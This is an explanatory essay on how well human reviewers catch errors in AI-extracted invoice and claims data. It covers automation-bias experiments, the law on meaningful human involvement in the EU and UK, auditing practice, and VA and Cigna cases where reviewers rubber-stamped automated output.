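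Ambiguous forms may explain some of the errors that survived double entry at the transplant registry. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* reports a randomised trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data for systematic reviews. Even after double-checking, the error rates, counted per study rather than per value, were 44.88% and 39.54% in the two groups of studies compared. The paper suggests trying three extractors. A third person would help with random slips, but may well read an ambiguous page the same way as the first two.

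Clearer instructions could help more. If the empty field is labelled "amount we have to pay, including tax", the clerk is less likely to settle for the bold figure. The shop could also give her a "can't tell" key. If she pressed it in half the cases where she would otherwise have guessed wrong, the 32 hidden errors would fall to 16, and the other 16 cases would go to someone who could phone the wholesaler.

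### Answering before the suggestion appears

In a commit-first design, the reviewer enters an answer before seeing the software's and can then change it. This takes about as long as blind keying, but the same person resolves any mismatch.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, with two ordinary ones. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Both ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The cognitive forcing functions required people to answer first, made them click to see the suggestion, or made them wait 30 seconds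 for it.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of those working alone did. Forcing designs closed nearly half of that gap. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

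Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people did about five percentage points worse with the forcing designs (roughly 67% against 72%). That estimate is rough, and the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, a reviewer using these designs on 10,000 fields with 100 errors would get 19 more of the wrong fields right but about 500 more of the correct ones wrong. But a printed total is far easier to read than carbohydrates are to estimate from a photograph, so a reviewer who typed the total first would seldom have reason to reject a correct value.

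Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who preferred or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A manager who chose the screen reviewers liked best might therefore let more errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also overload people and make them perform worse. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 12 fields would add six minutes to every invoice.

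The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among people who don't, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, a gain that could be due to chance.

No published trial seems to have tested a commit-first screen, where the reviewer enters a value before seeing the software's, on extracted fields. One likely problem is that a reviewer who knows she will see the software's answer may key her own carelessly. Another is that she may change a correct entry to match the software's wrong one, as can also happen in double entry. If the shop stores her first entry, it can at least count how often she does this.

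### Linking each value to its place on the page

A source link takes the reviewer from a value to the spot in the document that supports it. UiPath's screen does this with a highlight and a small image. Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, says it links every extraction to the exact section of the source. These links save searching, so reviewers might look at the source more often.

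The only randomised trial of such a design for document extraction tested the Data Abstraction Assistant, and people extracted the values. The program shows an article beside the data form. Users can pin the location of a passage and copy its text into the form, according to *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, which describes the plan for the trial. Each of the 26 pairs of participants worked on six articles: two with the program, two with ordinary checking by a second person, and two with independent extraction by both people. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time*, by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, reports early results from the trial.

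| Method | Items wrong | Average time per article |
|---|---|---|
| One person extracts with links, another checks | 18% | about 90 minutes |
| One person extracts without links, another checks | 17% | about 90 minutes |
| Two people extract independently | 17% | 142 minutes |

The saving in the paper's title came from dropping the second independent extraction, and checking without links saved just as much. In the trial's final analysis, the linked method took 20 minutes longer per article than ordinary checking and was no more accurate. People had to create the links by hand, which extraction software does instantly, so the extra time may not apply to a review queue. The lack of an accuracy gain is more worrying, since the checkers had the links in front of them.

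Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that makes a language model highlight the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. To test whether the highlights help people check answers, the researchers gave 63 students maths problems and reading questions with answers from several models. Each student judged ten answers, all with highlights or all without, with at most two minutes for each.

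| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

Highlights made students faster and more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Results varied widely within each group of about 30, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still raise accuracy over a realistic set of answers, because most of a model's answers are right. In 10,000 fields with 100 errors, the same rates would mean about 560 fewer false alarms and 17 more missed errors. That is a bad trade for bank account numbers, because a false alarm takes a minute to check and a missed error could lose the whole payment.

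The link may also point to the wrong place. *EVis+* (2026) describes a system that supports its claims with quotations from geoscience papers. An automatic check of 1,338 quotations found 92.7% of them in the papers, but only 24.1% word for word. Of those found, 95.4% named the right publication. A highlight that depends on an exact match would fail for most of these quotations. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) reports this problem in a tool that highlights evidence in PDFs, and the study also had to leave out a document whose pages were images of text. Many invoices arrive as scans, so a tool has to run OCR before it can highlight them.

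Even a link to a real passage may not lead to the evidence the model used for the value. *OmniTrace* (2026) compares the sources a model cites with those a tracing method identifies while the model writes its answer. For documents, hiding the traced passages did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the same number of cited ones. A reviewer who follows a model's own citation may therefore be reading a justification the model added to its answer.

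*PaperTrail* (2026) notes that little research has examined how experts use such links. For the print shop, the main danger is that the reviewer looks only where the link points. The field and the crop beside it both show 1,840.00. If the screen highlighted every amount near the foot of the invoice, she would also see 2,208.00 and have to choose between them. Nobody seems to have tested that design on invoices either.

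### Marking only the doubtful fields

Selective flagging directs reviewers to the fields most likely to be wrong, and UiPath's red and yellow confidence scores can be used this way. Sending reviewers only the low-scoring fields saves the most time but leaves all errors in high-scoring fields uncorrected. If reviewers still see all the fields instead, the unmarked ones look correct to them.

Breast screening has used a similar system, in which a computer puts prompts on mammograms where it detects a possible sign of cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what happens when the computer misses a cancer. They chose 60 sets of mammograms, 30 from women with cancer. The computer had marked the cancer correctly in only ten of those 30, marked only other places in 11, and marked nothing in nine.

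Twenty trained readers saw mammograms with a computer's marks, after being told to examine the films in the normal way first. A reader caught a cancer by recommending that the woman come back for further tests. The readers did so poorly that the researchers asked 19 others to judge the same films without the marks, to check whether the cancers were just hard to see.

| What the computer had marked | Cancers caught by readers who saw the marks | Cancers caught by readers who did not |
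|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 21% | 46% |

The readers who saw no marks caught more than twice as many of the unmarked cancers. Some of these cancers were probably invisible, so the researchers had six experienced readers look again and excluded six cases. Readers with marks still caught only 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without marks. Marks did not clearly help readers find the cancers that the computer marked correctly, but they made readers slightly less likely to recall healthy women.

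Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when there were no marks, or may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because it was unmarked. The second explanation would apply to the print shop's reviewer if she half-noticed that the total looked low, saw that it was green, and moved on.

This evidence is limited because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The largest gap is based on nine cancers. Readers had used the same system in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. In that earlier trial, the marks had no significant effect on average performance. But later experiments, summarised in *The message matters*, also found that people were more likely to miss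 a cancer the computer had failed to mark than if they had worked without the computer.

Whether marking fields helps reviewers depends on how many of the errors the marks cover. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 50 of them without marks. With marks, they catch 80% of the errors in marked fields and 20% of those in unmarked fields. If the software marks 70 of the errors, reviewers catch 62. If it marks only 40, they catch 44, fewer than without marks. At these rates, marks help only if they cover more than half of the errors. Errors such as a net amount in the total field are the most likely to go unmarked, because the software read the characters correctly.

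Warning people may help if the warning is strong enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the downsides of relying on the computer made no difference at first, but that a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced their over-reliance. The warning should also cover the kind of error the reviewer needs to catch. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists allowed for the system's false alarm rate when it reported a cancer, but not when it reported none. That is largely sensible, because the false alarm rate is a poor guide to how many cancers the system misses. A reviewer looking at unmarked fields needs to know how many of the errors are in those fields. The shop could find out by having someone key a random sample of them, and could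 mix a few unmarked fields into each batch of doubtful ones.

### Making confirmation cost as much as correction

Correcting a value usually takes more effort than confirming it. In the emissions experiment, people who had to type their corrections accepted more wrong values. Beck and colleagues add that their task may have been too short to show the full effect, because typing may feel like more of a burden as people tire.

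The shop could make accepting a value take as little effort as rejecting it, with one key for each, and have a second person correct the rejected values. It could also make both take more effort by having the reviewer type the value whether or not she agrees with it. That probably backfires if the software's value is visible, since she can copy 1,840.00 from the screen without looking at the page, which adds work without catching errors. Hiding the value prevents copying, but the design is then blind keying.

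An easier step is to remove any button that confirms many fields at once, such as UiPath's "Continue & save", at least for the total, the bank account and the due date. Reviewers might respond by ticking all the boxes as fast as they can, which could be detected by measuring the time they spend on each field. The emissions experiment changed only the effort of correcting a value, and no trial on extracted fields seems to have raised the effort of confirming one.

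### Rotating reviewers

Rotation changes who checks a supplier's invoices, or gives each reviewer a different kind of document every hour or so. It requires little beyond training. None of the studies discussed so far tested it in a review queue, but two earlier results suggest that it could help. At the transplant registry, a different operator caught more errors than the one who had keyed the form. In the flight simulator, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. Alternating between layouts the software reads well and layouts it reads badly might have a similar effect, because reviewers would regularly see errors.

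Rotating reviewers could also lose useful knowledge. Someone who handles the wholesaler's invoices every week will learn that the software confuses the net and gross totals on them, but a new reviewer may not know this. The shop could list the software's known errors on each supplier's invoices and show the list beside the invoice.

### Using a second AI system as the second reader

Blind keying takes a person's time. A second AI system could instead extract the same fields in seconds, without seeing the first system's values, and people would check only the mismatches. Two 2025 studies tested whether AI is good enough to be the second reader in systematic reviews.

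In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) had two researchers, in separate sessions, each ask the model 22 questions about each of 11 papers on preventing falls, which gave 484 answers. They compared these with data that two people had extracted independently and then agreed on. The answers were correct or satisfactory in 92.4% of cases and contained false information in 5.2%. The work took 3.5 hours with the model, compared with 25 to 30 hours for people.

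The researchers decided in advance that the model would qualify as a second reviewer if at least 80% of its answers were correct and less than 10% were false. These thresholds don't measure whether the model's mistakes differ from the first reader's, and a second reader is useful only if they do. The comparison between the two sessions doesn't measure this either. The sessions agreed 94.1% of the time, but the researchers compared the grades that the answers received, such as "completely correct" or "false", so the sessions counted as agreeing if both invented a figure.

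Agreement fell to 77.2% when the paper did not report the information. The model also gave more false answers in these cases, although the researchers had tried to prevent this by first asking whether the study had collected the data. The equivalent on an invoice is a field the supplier left out, such as a discount or purchase order number. If two runs give different values for a field, the page may not contain one. The same model is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, so a second run is a weak check on the first.

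Helms Andersen and colleagues compared Elicit and ChatGPT on 90 items from 30 articles. Elicit's answers were incomplete or wrong for ten items and ChatGPT's for 14. Both tools made mistakes on four of the same items, but the mistake was identical on only one, where each left out the same figures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be expected to overlap on one or two items. With numbers this small, the difference may be chance, but all four items involved tables, which suggests that some material is hard for both tools.

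An automatic comparison of the two tools' answers would have flagged 19 of the 90 items, assuming correct answers always matched. A person who resolved those 19 correctly would have removed 22 of the 24 errors while looking at about a fifth of the data. The other two errors were the same mistake, made by both tools. The researchers propose a similar arrangement in which a person and an AI extract data independently and a second person resolves the mismatches. They tested only searchable PDFs, not scans, so the results may be too optimistic for paper invoices.

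For the nine less important fields on the print shop's invoices, whether a second system works better than a check by eye depends on how many errors the two systems share. Over 10,000 invoices, the first system makes 900 errors in these fields. If the second makes the same mistake in a tenth of those cases, 90 errors pass unnoticed, compared with 450 after a check by eye, and people would have to look at fewer than 2% of the fields. If the systems shared two-thirds of the errors, 600 would pass, and the check by eye would be better. The second system is better as long as it shares fewer than the 450 errors a reviewer would miss.

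The print shop can reduce the number of errors its two systems share. If both receive their text from the same OCR engine, they will both get the same misread digit. If both have the same vague instruction to find the "total", they may both choose the net amount. Using different engines, or giving one system the page image and the other the OCR text, should make their mistakes less alike. The instructions need to be clear as well as different, because two systems can misinterpret different instructions and still return the same wrong value.

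When two systems make the same mistake, the reviewer sees two matching values and has more reason to believe them than she would a single value. If the queue shows only mismatches, she never sees the field. The shop should therefore have a clerk key a random sample of the fields on which the systems agree, without seeing the extracted values. It should also keep keying the bank account field by hand until that sample is large enough to show how often both systems are wrong.

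## When a human check counts as oversight in law and practice

The print shop types in bank account details by hand to protect its own money. When an office uses extracted data to decide a disability claim or a loan application, a mistake can harm someone else, and several laws require meaningful human involvement. These laws differ in which decisions they cover and what the human reviewer has to do.

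### Decisions about people and payments to suppliers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

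In their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, the EU's data protection regulators say that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

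A careful reviewer would agree with accurate software most of the time, so a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that the review is careful. The organisation needs other evidence, such as the reviewer's results on deliberately planted errors or a record of what the reviewer opened.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a lender refused a woman a loan because of a German credit agency's score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies when a bank clerk signs the refusal, if the bank in practice follows the score.

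This matters for extraction because reviewers usually check inputs. Suppose a lender's software reads an applicant's payslip, a clerk confirms the monthly pay, and a model turns it into a score that the lender almost always follows. Her check may make the score more accurate, but nobody has considered whether to lend. Under the court's reasoning, the check probably doesn't count as human involvement in the decision.

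The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' test into statute. The Act is otherwise more permissive, allowing most significant automated decisions provided that the organisation informs people and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so software that decides a disability claim from medical notes faces stricter rules than software that decides a loan from payslips.

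The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. However, a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still confirm a wrong total, and the Article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, describes defining when oversight is "truly 'effective'" as a challenge and says testing for compliance is likely to be complex.

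The Article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Both may be looking at the match the system proposed, so their checks are not necessarily independent.

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

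The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One example in its recitals is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is a fair description of extraction. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that copies a claimant's date of birth from a form may be exempt, but one that uses the form to score the claimant is not.

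| Use of extracted data | Rules on automated decisions (EU and UK) | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, to decide a disability benefit | Apply if nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision | Applies from December 2027, unless the tool does only a narrow or preparatory task |
| Payslips, to score a loan applicant | Apply, and the score itself may be the decision | Applies from December 2027 |
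| Supplier invoices, to make a payment | Mostly don't apply | Doesn't apply |

Paying the paper wholesaler is not a significant decision about an individual, so the print shop can review its invoices badly without breaking any of these rules. Financial auditors are the outsiders most likely to test the human check on invoices.

### What an auditor looks for behind a signature

Companies listed in the United States must keep controls that prevent or detect significant errors in their accounts, and at larger companies an outside auditor tests these controls. A person's approval of extracted invoices can be one of them. The standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors, require them to judge whether the control would work as designed and whether a competent person with the necessary authority actually carried it out.

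Auditors can question the reviewer, watch her work, inspect documents or repeat the check themselves, but questioning alone isn't enough. A 2013 alert from the board's staff warned that a sign-off by itself gives little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor should find out what the reviewer compared, which differences she would have investigated and what she did about those she found.

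Rechecking approved invoices reveals little about the reviewer when the software is usually right. If the software gets 1% of totals wrong and nobody reviews them, an auditor who draws 25 approved invoices at random will still find every total correct 78% of the time. That result is good evidence that the accounts are accurate, but poor evidence that the reviewer checked them. To test her, the auditor needs either a log of what she opened or invoices that contained errors when she received them, such as ones that were later corrected or had errors planted in them.

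### Eighty-five thousand approvals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, applied several of these tests to one employee. Its report *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns a benefits officer in Philadelphia who gave final approval to disability decisions before payment. Colleagues had prepared the decisions, so the case is not evidence about deference to software, but the officer's job was much like that of a final reviewer in a queue.

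| Evidence | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Volume, fiscal years 2022 to 2024 | 85,311 approvals, against an average of 4,532 for others in the role |
| Average time per claim | 4.7 minutes, against 21.1 nationally |
| Documents opened in six months | About 17,700 for about 15,600 decisions; 28 were claim applications and 91% were summaries of the decision itself |
| Random sample, checked again | 27 of 32 approvals contained at least one error |
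| Routine quality reviews | The officer met the standard every year |

Reading only the summary is like checking an extracted total against the software's own crop of the document, because the reviewer doesn't see the full source. One veteran had listed sleep apnoea on his application, but a reviewer could not tell from the summary that colleagues had overlooked it. In another case, a lawyer without authority to act for the veteran had signed the application, and the VA overpaid about $14,300.

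The routine reviews covered about three claims a month, less than 1% of the officer's work. The investigators think this is why the reviews missed the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation. If 27 in 32 approvals had errors by the routine reviewers' standard, three random approvals would all be error-free less than once in 200 months. The routine reviewers must have counted fewer things as errors or overlooked them. They may have been more lenient about procedural faults that didn't directly affect anyone's benefits, which were present in over half of the sampled approvals.

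Local managers argued that the officer handled simple claims that a supervisor had already screened. But only about 55% of the claims involved three or fewer conditions, and the supervisor told investigators that not every claim had been screened.

### How a quota sets the time for each item

The managers had a reason to defend the arrangement. In 2024 the Philadelphia office had to complete about 62,000 claims for its director to earn a "fully successful" rating, and this officer's approvals accounted for 36% of that target. One assistant manager wrote that it would take four people to replace the officer. In October 2023 the office limited the officer to eight to ten approvals an hour, but this still left only six to eight minutes for each and did not ensure that the officer opened the documents.

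A quota limits the time a reviewer can spend on each item, whatever the written instructions require. Suppose the print shop's reviewer works six hours a day and must clear 400 invoices. She has 54 seconds for each invoice, or two seconds for each of its 27 fields. If a proper check takes ten seconds per field, she can check only 80 invoices a day. The manager who set the quota has in effect decided that at least four-fifths of the fields will not be properly checked.

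Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent even less time per item. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PXDX that checked whether the company accepted the test on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Laws and regulations in many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many such cases they had handled.

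Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. A former executive who helped conceive the system said the company's lawyers had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

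The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong. A signature given in 1.2 seconds added no medical judgement, but the matching rules might still have been right in most cases. Appeals wouldn't reveal the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. An outside doctor overturned the one denial that ProPublica followed to the end.

VA staff have described similar pressure more recently. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that benefits staff who miss their production targets risk a process that can end in dismissal, and a lawyer who represents veterans thinks some staff have an incentive to click approve because the AI said the claim was fine. The VA replied that its accuracy is improving, and its published data show about 83% of claims free of errors, up from a low of around 79% in 2024. An official in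 the inspector general's office said her team finds more errors than the VA does because the VA uses a limited checklist. Accuracy measured this way can rise even if errors outside the checklist increase.

### Extracted blood pressures and the duty to check everything

The VA has also tried something much closer to a review queue. In December 2021 it began using software to extract blood pressure readings and medicines from veterans' treatment records and put them on a summary sheet for the employee deciding whether to raise a disability rating. Each sheet included a note that the software didn't search every source and that the employee had to check the rest by hand.

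VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found faults in 28 of the 60 sheets it examined. One gave a reading dated 1902, more than half a century before the veteran was born, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressures. Another showed only two of the three readings taken on one day. The employee appears to have used only those two and raised the rating, though the third reading would have ruled out an increase. Staff told investigators that colleagues might decide from the sheet alone, despite the note.

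Of the 60 decisions, 16 were wrong. The investigators mainly blamed unclear instructions, including an email that allowed staff to rely on a single reading. VA staff later reviewed 35 decisions that rested on one reading and found that 27 needed correcting. A reviewer could have made those mistakes even after checking the software perfectly, so automation bias may not explain them.

The checks on the software were no better. Internal reviewers reported that the sheets were 100% accurate, including ones that the investigators had found deficient. A contractor then examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one. The VA inspector general's online tracker lists the office's recommendation to fix the sheets as implemented in December 2025.

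Before that, the department had asked its lawyers whether staff could safely rely on one reading. The lawyers saw minimal risk, partly because employees had to review all the evidence meticulously whatever the sheet contained. They treated this duty as a safeguard, although the sheet existed to save employees from searching the records themselves.

### The case against relying on the reviewer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems by letting agencies and vendors point to a human who is supposed to catch mistakes.

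Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should present evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan. Under this proposal, an organisation would have to measure what share of extraction errors its reviewers catch before relying on their review, which few organisations seem to do.

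Requiring involvement to be meaningful answers part of his objection. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would surely fail the European test. But a conscientious reviewer with enough time, authority and information could pass it and still miss half of the errors, as many of the careful checkers in earlier studies did, and the remaining error rate might be unacceptable.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of such a system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

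The warning on the VA's summary sheet could have the same effect, because it makes any omission the employee's fault. In the Philadelphia case, the investigators documented the officer's errors, but they also quoted the managers who knew about the speed and welcomed the output, and they addressed both recommendations to the head of the benefits administration. One way to decide whether a reviewer is to blame is to ask whether a careful colleague with the same screen and quota would have caught the error. If not, the fault lies mostly with whoever designed the job.

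### What a reviewer can still do

Defenders of human review can reply that it does more than catch wrong values. A named approver gives an auditor or an unhappy claimant somebody to question. The prospect of an inspection also makes people more careful. In Philadelphia, other officers rechecked claims their supervisor had already screened, because they would be charged with any remaining error. This fits Lyberg's defence of quality control, but the prospect of inspection had little visible effect on the officer whose three reviews a month kept turning up no errors.

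People are also needed for cases that the software can't handle. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examines a system that extracts data from death certificates and claim forms and grants benefits to survivors without human involvement. The system sends every claim it can't grant to staff. This is consistent with a VA official's assurance to Congress, reported by MeriTalk, that no AI in the department's systems makes denials. The evidence supported most of the roughly 8,100 automatic grants, but at least 2% led to improper payments and nearly all had legal or procedural faults, such as letters that omitted the findings in the claimant's favour. The software also couldn't recognise when a case needed a fuller explanation.

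A 2022 law had required the VA to tell Congress how it would follow the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The inspector general found that the VA's plan didn't disclose that this system was end-to-end. Adding a person who quickly confirmed every grant would have satisfied the wording of that principle, but it probably wouldn't have corrected the letters, because their errors came from a fault in the rules that needed to be fixed only once.

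Staff's use of the power to override software also needs checking. VA staff overrode warnings in their claims software 50,800 times between April and September 2024, according to VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026). Staff need this power because the warnings don't always fit the evidence or current policy. But a dozen improper overrides cost more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG* report on the review. A record that staff could overrule the software doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

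Green's argument is compatible with most of this reply. The print shop can keep a named approver for each payment and send unreadable invoices to a clerk without claiming that either step catches most wrong totals. That claim becomes dangerous when the shop uses it to justify buying weaker software or no longer testing the software it has.
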